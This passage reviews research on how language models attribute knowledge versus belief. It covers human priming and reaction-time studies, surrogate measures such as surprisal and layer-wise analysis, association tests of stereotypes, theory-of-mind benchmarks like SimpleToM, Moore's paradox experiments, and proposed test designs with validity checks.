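Psychologists often measure how quickly people respond, because they can't read word probabilities directly from a person's mind. In priming, an earlier item makes a related one easier to process. *Eyes as windows to minds* (Fischer and Engelhardt, 2019), which describes such methods for philosophers, gives the example that people respond to "bank" faster after "money" than after "honey". The usual explanation is that reading "money" partly activates related concepts.

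Reading times can also reveal inferences that people make without being asked to. If people who read that Carol is sewing assume she has a needle, they should slow down when the text says that the job would be easier if she had one. Such slowdowns can occur even without an association between two words. "Scissors" on its own does not prime "paper", but people still take longer to read about someone cutting paper with a saw than with scissors.

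Similarly, a reader who thinks Nora knows the time might slow down at "Nora had no idea what time it was". The best-known experiments on knowledge and belief are more direct. They either tell participants that a character knows or thinks something, or ask them to judge whether she does.

### Predicting behaviour after "knows" and "thinks"

In *Knowledge Attributions and Behavioral Predictions*, Turri had people judge predictions as quickly as they could. In one text, a woman driving towards an intersection either "thinks" or "knows" that her destination is to the south. Participants then saw "The woman will turn" for three seconds, a cross for a second and a half, and then "south" or "north". They pressed a key to say whether the completed sentence fitted the story. Each person did 32 of these trials, mixed with 30 fillers.

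Turri analysed data from 72 people. They took 915 milliseconds on average to respond after "knows" and 972 after "thinks", a difference of 57 milliseconds, or about a third of a standard deviation.

The result is not very robust. When Turri used a stricter rule for removing unusual response times, the reported p-value was .042, which fits only a one-tailed test. The usual two-tailed value would be about .08. Participants may also have traded some accuracy for speed. When the prediction fitted the story, they were right 95.5% of the time after "knows" and 97.7% after "thinks". When it did not fit, accuracy was slightly higher after "knows" and the gain in speed was about the same, so this trade-off can't explain the whole effect.

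Participants also had four and a half seconds to guess the last word before it appeared. The 57 milliseconds may therefore reflect how confident they were that the woman would turn south, rather than how long they took to work that out. "Thinks" could have lowered their confidence by hinting that she was wrong about her destination, even though she would turn south either way.

Turri considered the objection that belief comes in degrees, so people have to decide how strongly the woman believes something before predicting what she will do. He replied that this would explain the effect rather than undermine it, and that people can also know things better or worse.

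In another experiment, which did not measure speed, 403 people read about Laurie, who is following a man called Josh. They rated whether she knows that he is in apartment 16E, whether she thinks he is there, and whether she will say he is there. Ratings of knowledge predicted ratings of what she will say better than ratings of belief did, with standardised weights of 0.53 and 0.36. But people may expect others to assert only what they know, so the result might not hold for actions other than telling someone where Josh is.

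### Judging knowledge and belief at speed

Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, found that people judged what someone knows faster than what she thinks. Judgments about knowledge would be expected to take longer if people worked out what someone knows by first working out what she believes. Participants read about Mira, who points her telescope at Neptune, and judged either "Mira knows she is looking at Neptune" or "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune". In one version of the story she had correctly looked up the planet's position, in another she had ignored her astronomy books, and in a third she had misread them and was looking for Mercury.

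The table gives average times for correct answers, in milliseconds. The last experiment used other factive verbs, such as "realize" and "recognize", and other non-factive ones, such as "believe" and "assume".

| Experiment | People recruited | Factive | Non-factive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, "knows" and "thinks" | 200 | 2,814 | 2,991 | 177 |
| Exact repeat | 501 | 2,486 | 2,546 | 60 |
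| French, "sait" and "pense" | 150 | 2,565 | 2,730 | 164 |
| English, other verbs | 250 | 2,363 | 2,433 | 70 |

Word frequency does not explain these differences. "Know that" is about one and a half times as common as "think that" in English, but in French the equivalent of "think that" is more common. The other factive verbs were also longer and less common than the non-factive ones.

Another possible explanation for the difference in speed is that "Mira thinks she is looking at Neptune" sounds odd when she plainly knows she is. The researchers had 537 people rate how normal each sentence sounded. These ratings could account for the whole difference when Mira was right, but not in the other two versions.

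The remaining evidence therefore comes from stories in which Mira does *not* know, and the difference was largest when she had ignored her books. Readers of that story can tell that she doesn't know which planet she is looking at, but they have to infer that she doesn't think it is Neptune, because her belief about the bright dot is never stated. This extra step could slow them down. The study is stronger evidence that people are quick to deny knowledge than that they are quick to attribute it.

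People might also be quick because they are judging something simpler than knowledge, such as whether Mira had access to the information. This would fit Rakoczy and Proft's distinction between a basic notion of knowledge and the adult one. *Is knowledge ascription primary relative to belief ascription?*, a preprint reporting three studies with about 5,000 people in total, tested this explanation. Some of its scenarios could not be judged by tracking access alone because they depended on how a character thinks of a thing, just as someone can know where Clark Kent is without knowing where Superman is. Participants were still faster to ascribe knowledge than belief in these scenarios.

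Bricker, in *The Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Knowledge Attribution*, found no such advantage. He showed 32 students in Finland pictures of a man called Steve, whose job is to count the cylinders on a table. A partition sometimes blocked his view of the back half. In different blocks, the students pressed a key when there were two cylinders, when Steve thought there were two, when he thought so and was right, or when he actually knew there were two. Judgments of knowledge took 789 milliseconds on average, and judgments of belief took almost exactly as long. Judgments that Steve had a true belief took 60 milliseconds longer.

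This is still evidence against the idea that people judge knowledge by checking for belief and then for truth. The evidence is limited, because the instructions listed two conditions for the true-belief task and only one for the knowledge task. Bricker had also taught the students that Steve knows the number only when he can see the whole table, so they could have answered by looking for the partition.

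Kispál and Kovacs, in *Evidence for Distinct Factive and Non-Factive Mentalization Systems in Adults and Infants*, came closer to a priming experiment. In their study, 32 adults and 24 infants aged 19 months watched videos of someone keeping track of a hidden ball. As the story changed, viewers had to replace a non-factive attribution, such as a false belief, with either another non-factive one or a factive one. Adults and infants looked towards the reappearing ball faster when the new attribution was also non-factive. The experiment needed no verbs and no questions about what the character knew, but a change from belief to knowledge could also involve a bigger change in what happens on screen.

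Even researchers who accept that knowledge judgments are faster disagree about why. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, objects that Phillips and colleagues' 2021 review does not explain why knowledge attribution has this advantage. Another commentary, *Are knowledge- and belief-reasoning automatic, and is this the right question?* (2021), points out that someone can be sensitive to a mental state without representing it. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to say whether a language model that distinguishes knowledge from belief should show the same effect.

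### What could replace response time

The time a model takes to produce a word is a poor measure of how difficult the word was. A standard language model passes every token through the same number of layers, however obvious the next word is, so its speed depends mainly on the hardware and the length of the text. Researchers have tried at least three other measures.

The simplest is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

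surprisal = −log₂ p(word)

A word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits. The log odds of one word against another are the difference between their surprisals. In 2013 Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that people's reading times rose roughly in proportion to surprisal across a very wide range of word probabilities. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that surprisal from larger, better models fitted reading times less well, partly because those models were better at predicting words such as names, which still slow people down.

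Surprisal is a reasonable substitute when the human measure is reading time. It is less suitable for Turri's experiment, in which people judged whether a prediction was correct. A model could give "south" a lower surprisal after "knows" because that verb makes the woman's direction more predictable, even if the model computes the answer no faster.

For models that reason in writing before they answer, researchers can count the tokens in the reasoning. Andrea de Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that this count predicted how long people took on seven kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic. This supports using token counts for problems that people have to work through, but it doesn't show that they would register an effect as small as 57 milliseconds. The reasoning may also be longer for other reasons, for example because the model restates the question or checks facts.

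The third measure is the layer at which an answer forms. A model's final step turns its internal activity into word probabilities. Researchers can apply this step to the activity at an earlier layer to see which word the model would have favoured if it had stopped there. They can then find the layer at which the eventual answer takes the lead and keeps it. Jennifer Hu, Michael Lepori and Michael Franke reported in 2025 that including changes across layers helped predict human responses, including response times, better than the final probabilities alone. On questions with a tempting wrong answer, models often favoured that answer in earlier layers.

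This method is the closest of the three to response time because it concerns what happens before the answer. But its final step is designed for the last layer and can give misleading results at earlier ones. A small difference might also fall within a single layer, so comparing the log odds at every layer would be better than recording only where the answer first appears. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies do not give outsiders for closed models.

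### Priming in language models

Language models show something like semantic priming. In 2020 Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz tested BERT on pairs of words that produce priming in people. BERT gave a sentence's missing word a higher probability when a related word came before the sentence than when an unrelated one did. The effect shrank as the sentence gave more information about the missing word. In informative sentences, the related word often made the missing word less likely.

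Priming can also make a model give a false answer. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze showed in 2020 that putting "Talk?" before "Birds can" could lead BERT to complete the sentence with "talk". Repeating a word may therefore raise its probability whether or not the word makes sense in context. If a passage about a character contains the word "knew", a later rise in the probability of "knew" would be weak evidence that the model attributes knowledge to the character.

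Priming can still reveal more than links between words. In 2022 Arabella Sinclair and colleagues tested whether models reuse the structure of a previous sentence. After a sentence like "The teacher gave the boy a book", many models gave a higher probability to another sentence with the same structure than after "The teacher gave a book to the boy". This happened even when the two sentences shared no nouns or verbs, though similarity in meaning made the effect stronger. A comparable result for knowledge would be that a story about someone who knows something raises the probability of "knew" in a later sentence about someone else.

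These models are far less capable than current ones, so the size of the effects may have changed.

### Association tests of social attitudes

Researchers have compared indirect and direct measures in models much more often for social attitudes than for knowledge. Many of the indirect measures come from the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how strongly people associate two ideas. Oldenhof and colleagues gave this test to Dutch speakers, who sorted words and names with two keys. Straattaal words shared a key with names typical of people with a migration background in some blocks, and with names typical of people without one in others. The 83 people in the analysis were faster and more accurate in the first arrangement. Their average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no association.

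Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for language models. Their version still pairs words with names but does not measure speed. Oldenhof and colleagues gave it to seven models, using 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. On a scale from −1 to 1, scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.1 at 0.80. Forty people who took a shorter version averaged 0.84, and they followed the stereotype for every word in 100 of the 160 tests they completed.

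In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different adaptation. They gave six models a sentence with two attributes, such as a pleasant word and an unpleasant one, and had them choose a name for each from a mixed list. For the direct measure, they replaced the names with the groups and asked the models whether they agreed with the resulting sentence. The table gives the range of stereotyped answers across the six models.

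| Stereotype | Indirect test | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45–86% | 0–7% |
| Disability | 49–91% | 0–17% |
| Gender and career | 48–94% | 0–38% |
| Gender and occupation | 73–100% | 0–55% |
| Race | 27–46% | 0–1% |
| Gender and science | 43–79% | 0–14% |

The two columns have different baselines, so the large gap between them is hard to interpret. The indirect test forced a choice. With five names from each group, a model choosing two at random would make the stereotyped pairing about 28% of the time, and one that always took a name from each group would do so 50% of the time. The direct test had a "neutral" option, which counted as unbiased, so a model could easily score zero. The figures for race are therefore not good evidence of a hidden stereotype. Those for gender and occupation are well above both chance levels, but a model might pair a man's name with a mostly male occupation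 and still reject a generalisation about men.

Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Llama models further on human preferences for harmless answers. The models' agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero, but their stereotyped choices on the indirect test stayed about the same. The difference in baselines can't explain this, because both tests were the same before and after training. Such training can evidently change a model's answers about a subject without changing its choices on a related task.

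Oldenhof and colleagues, by contrast, found that indirect and direct results tended to agree in models. The correlation was 0.58 when the indirect test did not name the categories and higher when it did, although they report the higher figure as 0.67 in one place and 0.73 in another. Among people, the correlation between the Implicit Association Test and direct ratings was only 0.19 and not statistically significant.

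This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' results, since a group of models could all score higher on one test and still rank in the same order on both. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human correlation was between individuals, while the model correlation also included versions that the researchers told to answer as someone who does or does not speak Straattaal. That instruction could raise or lower both scores together.

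Naming the categories also raised the models' scores on the indirect test by 0.36 on average, but did not change people's scores. Researchers testing knowledge attribution should therefore keep the words "knowledge" and "belief" out of the instructions. The direct and indirect versions should also offer equivalent answers, so "it's unclear" should be an option in both or in neither.

None of these studies tests the concept of knowledge. A similar test could have a model match "know" and "think" with words such as "saw" and "guessed", but a good score would show only that the model associates "know" with seeing. It might still treat Nora's stopped watch like a working one when judging whether she knows the time.

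### A priming test for "know" and "think"

One possible priming test would put an unrelated sentence with a missing verb after a short passage about Nora. In one version of the passage, Nora reads the time from her working watch, and in the other she reads it from a stopped watch that happens to be right. Neither version contains "know", "think" or a similar verb. The unrelated sentence is "Across town, the baker ___ that the road was closed", which gives no hint of whether the baker knew this or only thought it. The test would measure whether "knew" becomes more likely after the version in which Nora knows the time.

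Two control passages can help estimate how much words like "stopped" favour "thought". They mention the same watches and use the same words as far as possible, but Nora puts the watch in a drawer without looking at it. The probabilities below are invented, and the log odds use natural logarithms.

| Passage before the baker's sentence | P(knew) | P(thought) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora reads the working watch | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
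| Nora reads the stopped watch | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| The working watch goes in a drawer | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| The stopped watch goes in a drawer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The priming effect is the difference between the first two passages minus the difference between the controls:

(0.41 − 0.00) − (0.17 − 0.04) = 0.28

Since e^0.28 is about 1.3, Nora's knowledge raises the odds of "knew" by about 30% beyond the effect of the vocabulary. Without the controls, the increase would have appeared to be 50%. For a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2, researchers could also count how often each verb follows the main words in the passages, and choose words with similar counts for both verbs.

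The baker's sentence should not hint at the answer, because priming in BERT faded when the sentence itself suggested one. Researchers should also repeat the test with other pairs of verbs, such as "realised" and "assumed". If only "knew" becomes more likely, the passage may have primed a particular word rather than a broader category. A version of the passage about Nora that contains "knew" would be a positive control, to check that the set-up can detect priming at all.

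A positive result could still come from the general theme of the passage, since a stopped watch suggests that something has gone wrong. Another version could test this by having Nora notice that her watch has stopped and read the time from the station clock instead. The passage would still mention the fault, but she would know the time, so "knew" should be about as likely for the baker as after the passage with the working watch.

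## Predicted actions and assertions

People's views about what someone knows affect their judgments of what that person should do or say. A juror may be confident that a defendant is guilty and still refuse to convict because she doesn't *know* it. If a language model attributes knowledge to characters, this should also affect its judgments about their actions and assertions. Researchers can test for this effect without asking the model what the characters know.

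### Knowledge as a licence to act

Predicting what someone *will* do often doesn't require distinguishing knowledge from belief, since Nora puts on her coat whether or not her watch works. Judgments about what she *should* do are a more promising test. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, argue that people should assert only what they know, and confidence does not seem to be enough for knowledge. In one earlier experiment, participants denied that a woman knew her lottery ticket had lost, although its chance of winning was one in ten million.

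In *Knowledge Central*, Turri, Friedman and Keefner tested whether knowledge also matters for action. In one of their stories, the health department has declared the water at a beach unsafe, but it botched the test and the water is fine. Alicia briefly examines the water and "thinks", "knows" or "is certain" that it is safe. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, including that she should let her children swim and that she should take down the warning sign. The analysis covered 518 people, who each read one version of one of four stories. The table gives the average ratings.

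| The character's conclusion | Thinks | Knows | Is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beach water is safe, despite a warning | 3.02 | 4.52 | 3.69 |
| The bagels contain no nuts, despite a warning | 2.85 | 3.99 | 3.31 |
| The bread contains trans fat, despite the menu | 4.86 | 5.30 | 5.25 |
| The Ferris wheel is unsafe | 4.96 | 5.70 | 5.65 |

"Knows" gave the character more licence to act than "thinks" in every story. In the beach story, it also gave more licence than "is certain", even though participants rated Alicia as about equally sure in both versions (5.64 and 5.75). The difference between "knows" and "is certain" was just short of statistical significance in the bagel story, and there was no difference in the other two.

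The stories differ in how dangerous it is to act on a mistake. If Alicia is wrong about the water, people may fall ill, whereas a man who wrongly reports a Ferris wheel only causes a delay. A second experiment reversed the risk in the first two stories, and again knowledge mattered more than certainty only when acting on a mistake was dangerous. However, ratings in the low-risk versions were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a difference.

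"Is certain" may also hint that Alicia is overconfident, especially after such a brief look. The gap remained when she used a portable test kit instead (4.47 for "knows" and 3.74 for "is certain"), so it does not depend on her having poor evidence. But these stories told participants that she knew, and an indirect test has to describe her situation and let the reader decide whether she knows.

### Predicting and judging behaviour in SimpleToM

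Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, did this for knowledge and ignorance. Their benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories, written by language models and checked by people. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The story never says what she sees or believes. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
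- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The first question measures knowledge attribution directly, and the other two measure it indirectly. A later version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
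|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All five models nearly always answered that the character was unaware, but often predicted or judged behaviour as if she had known. In one scenario, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's reasoning mentioned the snake but not that the neighbour couldn't see it, and it predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

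Reminding a model of its answer about awareness greatly improved its accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o improved slightly more on behaviour, from 49.5% to 82.8%, but reached only 42.2% on judgment. The models could evidently use the information when reminded of it, but often didn't otherwise. *DialToM* (2026) reports that another benchmark, RecToM, found a similar gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour.

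Some newer models still show the gap. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used 297 of the stories. GPT-5.6 Luna, set to low reasoning effort, scored 87.2% on awareness but 31.0% on behaviour and judgment combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning off, scored 90.2% and 55.4%. Both models are inexpensive and ran with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do better.

Accuracy also depends on the type of story. In the false-belief experiment described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-5 almost always correctly predicted where a misinformed character would look, even at low reasoning effort. It did much worse on SimpleToM's stories about supermarkets and toolboxes, perhaps because they are less like the standard test.

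The benchmark also has a serious weakness, because the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right answer about judgment is always that the action was reasonable. A model biased towards negative answers would therefore do well on awareness and badly on judgment without distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. This bias can't explain the low scores on behaviour, where the model chooses between two actions.

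High scores on the indirect questions can be just as misleading. OpenJev-0.6B, a small model that only selects from given options, got 83.5% of the behaviour and judgment questions right, far more than GPT-5.6 Luna. But it got only 3.7% of the awareness questions right, so it is very unlikely to have reached its other answers by recognising that the characters were unaware.

Chung and colleagues also tested reminders on Jev, a larger model of the same type. Without a reminder, Jev predicted behaviour correctly in 65.0% of 200 stories. Adding the awareness question to the prompt raised this to 80.5%, and adding Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. Supplying "No" every time instead produced exactly the same choices, so the benefit did not depend on Jev inferring what each character knew. Stories in which Mary has seen the mould, so that "Yes" is the right answer, would help to separate the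 effect of inferring what she knows from the effect of the supplied "No".

Brief training and answered examples also recover part of the missing performance, but the gains are uneven. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness questions and 28.9% on behaviour questions. The behaviour score rose to 63.2% with a reminder, 69.7% with brief extra training and 66.0% with an answered example. But the example also lowered accuracy on judgment questions from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the model answered both behaviour and judgment questions from one stable understanding of what the character knows, an example that helped with one should not have hurt the other.

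"Was that reasonable?" is ambiguous, though. It can mean "reasonable given what Mary knew" or "a good idea given the mould", and a model that reads it the second way will answer wrongly even if it recognises that she was unaware of the mould. SimpleToM also compares knowledge only with ignorance. Mary has no true belief about the mould, so even a perfect score would not show that a model distinguishes knowledge from true belief.

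### Consistency across tasks

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), Julian Jara-Ettinger's group at Yale University tested whether a model's predictions were consistent with each other. In the first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told the model what was in the containers, what Jason believed was in them and which fruit he liked, and asked which container he would open. They used all 243 combinations and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket".

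GPT-4o's answers were compared with several sets of rules for predicting Jason's choice. They agreed best with the rules designed to match human judgment, which combine beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. Simpler rules that left out one or more of these factors matched the answers less closely.

The second task had the same structure, but the character is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Each combination has an exact counterpart in the first task, so a general understanding of how beliefs and desires lead people to act should produce similar answers. But GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions instead, the correlation between settings was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

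GPT-4o's predictions and inferences also often failed to match within a setting. Suppose it infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples. If it is then told that he dislikes apples, with everything else the same, it should predict that he walks to the basket. This check tests only whether the model's own answers are consistent, so the model can pass without agreeing with people.

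The comparison between settings is less clear. A person might walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a romance, so the two tasks are equivalent only if the walk and the wait are both short enough. The right answer to the first task was "box" in 85% of combinations, and small differences can weaken a correlation when answers vary so little. Muchovej and colleagues also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their method is now more useful than their result for that model.

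### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." Yet the sentence could be true, since people can forget where they went. The usual explanation for the absurdity is that someone who asserts something presents herself as believing or knowing it. Moore's speaker presents herself as believing that she went, then denies believing it. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" also sounds odd, which some philosophers take as evidence that assertion requires knowledge.

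Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested the belief version on 12 models: 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They began with 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings:

- "but that's okay" (ordinary)
- "but I don't believe that" (Moorean)
- "but it isn't" (contradictory)

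The models were told that someone called Robin had made the statement, and were asked whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted Moorean sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than contradictions, as people do in a similar task. With reasoning turned on, every model family accepted Moorean sentences less often. The Qwen models and Haiku then rejected nearly all of them, but K2 and Gemma still accepted about half.

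The models were generally no more likely to accept Moorean sentences when the second half was reworded or a remark about another gate was inserted in the middle, so they had not simply memorised one wording.

The researchers then kept the sentence but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks students to read aloud the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Robin's remark makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing it. The table shows how much the worksheet raised acceptance, in percentage points, compared with a version in which Robin was only making a comment.

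| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, about the sentence on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary, about the sentence on the worksheet | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, about something else ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that") | −4 | +10 |

The worksheet made the models somewhat more lenient in general, especially without reasoning. But the first row exceeds the larger control by 47 points with reasoning and by 25 without it. The models' answers clearly depended on whether Robin was asserting the first half or reading it.

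### Speakers and listeners

So far the models had only judged what Robin said. Zheng and colleagues next tested whether these judgments fitted the models' own predictions of what Robin would say. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering when a speaker would say it:

p(situation | sentence) ∝ p(situation) × p(sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, the last term is zero, so the listener should rule out that situation, however common it is.

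The researchers wrote 12 situations based on the models' suggestions of why Robin might say such things. In one, Robin has no evidence about the gate. In another, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes Robin believe that it isn't. Similarly, someone standing on a glass skywalk might have seen the inspection results and still not believe that it will hold.

As the speaker, the model read a situation and rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences: that the gate was closed, that it wasn't, that Robin didn't know, and the Moorean sentence. As the listener, it read one of these sentences and rated how likely each situation was.

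The two sets of answers often conflicted. In the skywalk-like situation, all the Gemma models, Haiku and the three larger Qwen models predicted that Robin would say the gate *wasn't* closed, and ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet as listeners, they judged that the Moorean sentence could plausibly have come from this situation. With reasoning on, models acting as listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34%.

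Part of this conflict may come from how the researchers converted ratings into "would say" and "would not say". As a speaker, Qwen3.5 9B gave the Moorean sentence a 4% share of its ratings in the skywalk-like situation, which counted as "would not say". But the sentence's shares in the other situations were also tiny, adding up to 22%. If all 12 situations are equally common, the formula gives the skywalk-like situation a probability of 0.04/0.26, or about 15%, close to the model's answer of 17% as a listener. In a similar situation where Robin's evidence was mixed, the formula gives about 4% and the model gave 11%, so some of the conflict remains. Zheng and colleagues used a cut-off because models often give a low rating instead of zero to something Robin would never say, but the size of the mismatch depends on that cut-off.

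They also concluded that most of the models' speakers followed the rule "assert only what you believe", rather than a rule requiring good evidence. This conclusion is too strong if it means that the models regard belief as sufficient for assertion. The question was what Robin was *likely* to say, not what Robin should say, and people who wrongly believe that a gate is open usually say that it is.

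The models' written reasoning suggests where their judgments came from. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in over 89% of their reasoning. Without context, 70% of the reasoning passages across all models cited the paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None worked out what Robin could properly assert from Robin's evidence and beliefs. In the skywalk-like situation, Haiku cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although the context gave Robin a reason to say it.

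A rule such as "Moorean sentences are absurd" is enough to answer the listener's question about an isolated sentence, but it is much less useful for predicting what Robin will say in a particular situation. Testing the two roles separately can therefore expose a model that is reciting a rule, even when its answers in one role look right. A mismatch between the roles does not prove that the model is reciting a rule, because people might be inconsistent too, and Zheng and colleagues did not give people both tasks.

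The same approach could be used for Gettier cases. A model may have learned that someone who reads a stopped clock does not know the time. If it also uses that distinction, its judgments about what such a person should do ought to match the inferences it makes in reverse, from a judgment about someone's action to how that person got their information.

### A test with confidence held fixed

A test of this kind needs two characters who are equally confident and equally right, only one of whom knows. Here is a possible story:

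> A notice at the lake warns people not to swim. Ines and Omar each have a box of test strips that turn green in clean water. Ines's strips work. Omar's are faulty and turn green in any water, but nobody has noticed. Ines tests the lake with one of her strips. It turns green, and she is 90% sure that the water is safe, which it is.

In the second version, Omar does the test with one of his own strips, so he is right by luck. Everything else stays the same. Half of the stories should give Ines the faulty strips instead, so that a preference for one name cannot affect the result. The stories do not use the words "know", "think" or "believe". The danger in them comes from acting on a mistake, which is the condition under which knowledge mattered most to Turri and colleagues' participants.

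The model answers two questions in separate conversations. The first is whether the character *will* tell a visitor that the water is safe. The answer should be the same for Ines and Omar, because they have seen the same result and are equally sure. If the model expects Omar to be more hesitant, it is treating him as if he knew about the fault, much as models in SimpleToM treated Mary as if she knew about the mould.

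The second question is whether the character *should* take down the notice on the strength of the test. Here the answers should differ if the model treats knowledge as a licence to act. A third version, in which Omar's strip turns green but the water is unsafe, shows how much the model responds to truth. These probabilities are invented:

| Version | P(will say it is safe) | P(should take down the notice) |
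|---|---|---|
| Ines, working strips, safe water | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Omar, faulty strips, safe water | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Omar, faulty strips, unsafe water | 0.90 | 0.05 |

When the water is safe, the odds in favour of taking down the notice are 4 to 1 for Ines and 2 to 3 for Omar, so they are six times as high when the character knows. The two versions match in whether the character is right and how confident the character is, so neither can explain the difference.

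The second question can be reversed to put the model in the listener's role. The model reads a version that doesn't say who tested the water, only that the strip turned green and the water was safe. An inspector who knows all the facts then says that the notice should have stayed up. If the inspector judges as the model did, the probability of this verdict is 0.2 when Ines did the test and 0.6 when Omar did. If the two were equally likely to have done it, the model should give Omar a probability of 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6), or 75%. A very different answer would suggest that the model was not using the same standard in both roles.

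The model could still be responding to the faulty strips rather than to the lack of knowledge. In another version, Omar has also read a reliable laboratory report that morning, and is still 90% sure. His strips are still faulty, but he now knows that the water is safe, so the odds should move back towards those for Ines. Other stories should use working equipment and make Omar's belief true by luck for a different reason. For example, someone might have swapped his sample for tap water, so that even an accurate strip gives him no evidence about the lake.

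People would need to answer the same questions for comparison, and a separate group should say whether each character knows. Some evidence suggests that people would respond as the test requires. In another experiment by Turri and colleagues, a taxi had destroyed a man's rose garden. Participants read either that 80% of the cabs on the road were Blue Cabs, or that video analysis showed this cab was 80% likely to be one. Both groups thought it about equally probable that a Blue Cab was responsible (78% and 77%). But those who read about the video analysis agreed more that the jurors knew a Blue Cab had done it (4.02 against 2.96 out of 7) and that the company should pay (4.55 against 3.61).

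Ratings of knowledge statistically accounted for the difference in verdicts, while ratings of certainty in a follow-up experiment did not. Turri and colleagues could not rule out that people first decide who should pay and then adjust what they say the jurors know. Asking one group about Omar's knowledge and another about the notice would at least prevent one answer from influencing the other.

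## How an indirect test is validated

A model might answer differently about Ines and Omar because it attributes knowledge to only one of them, or because of something else, such as the word "faulty". To validate a test, researchers have to find out what its scores depend on.

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's abilities the same way and contrasts them with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Showing that a test measures such an ability therefore requires combining several kinds of evidence.

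Many published tests of language models come with little or no evidence that they are valid. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 specialists review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

### Seven checks

A test should first detect a contrast for which researchers already know the right answer, such as whether John saw Anna move his book. If it can't, its failure to separate Nora's working watch from the stopped one would not be evidence that the model treats the two cases alike.

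The test should also respond to justification, not just truth. Otherwise it may measure only whether the character is right. The two stories about Nora can show whether it does, because she is right in both.

Scores should not depend on how common or plausible a word is. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) describes how researchers missed this dependence in the Winograd Schema Challenge. Its sentences resemble "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small", and the model has to say what is too small. By 2020, models got over 90% right. Researchers then deleted the first half of each sentence, leaving fragments such as "because it's too small", and models still chose the right noun more often than chance. They must have been relying partly on associations between words. The passages in which Nora puts her watch in a drawer without looking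 at it would expose the same problem in a priming test.

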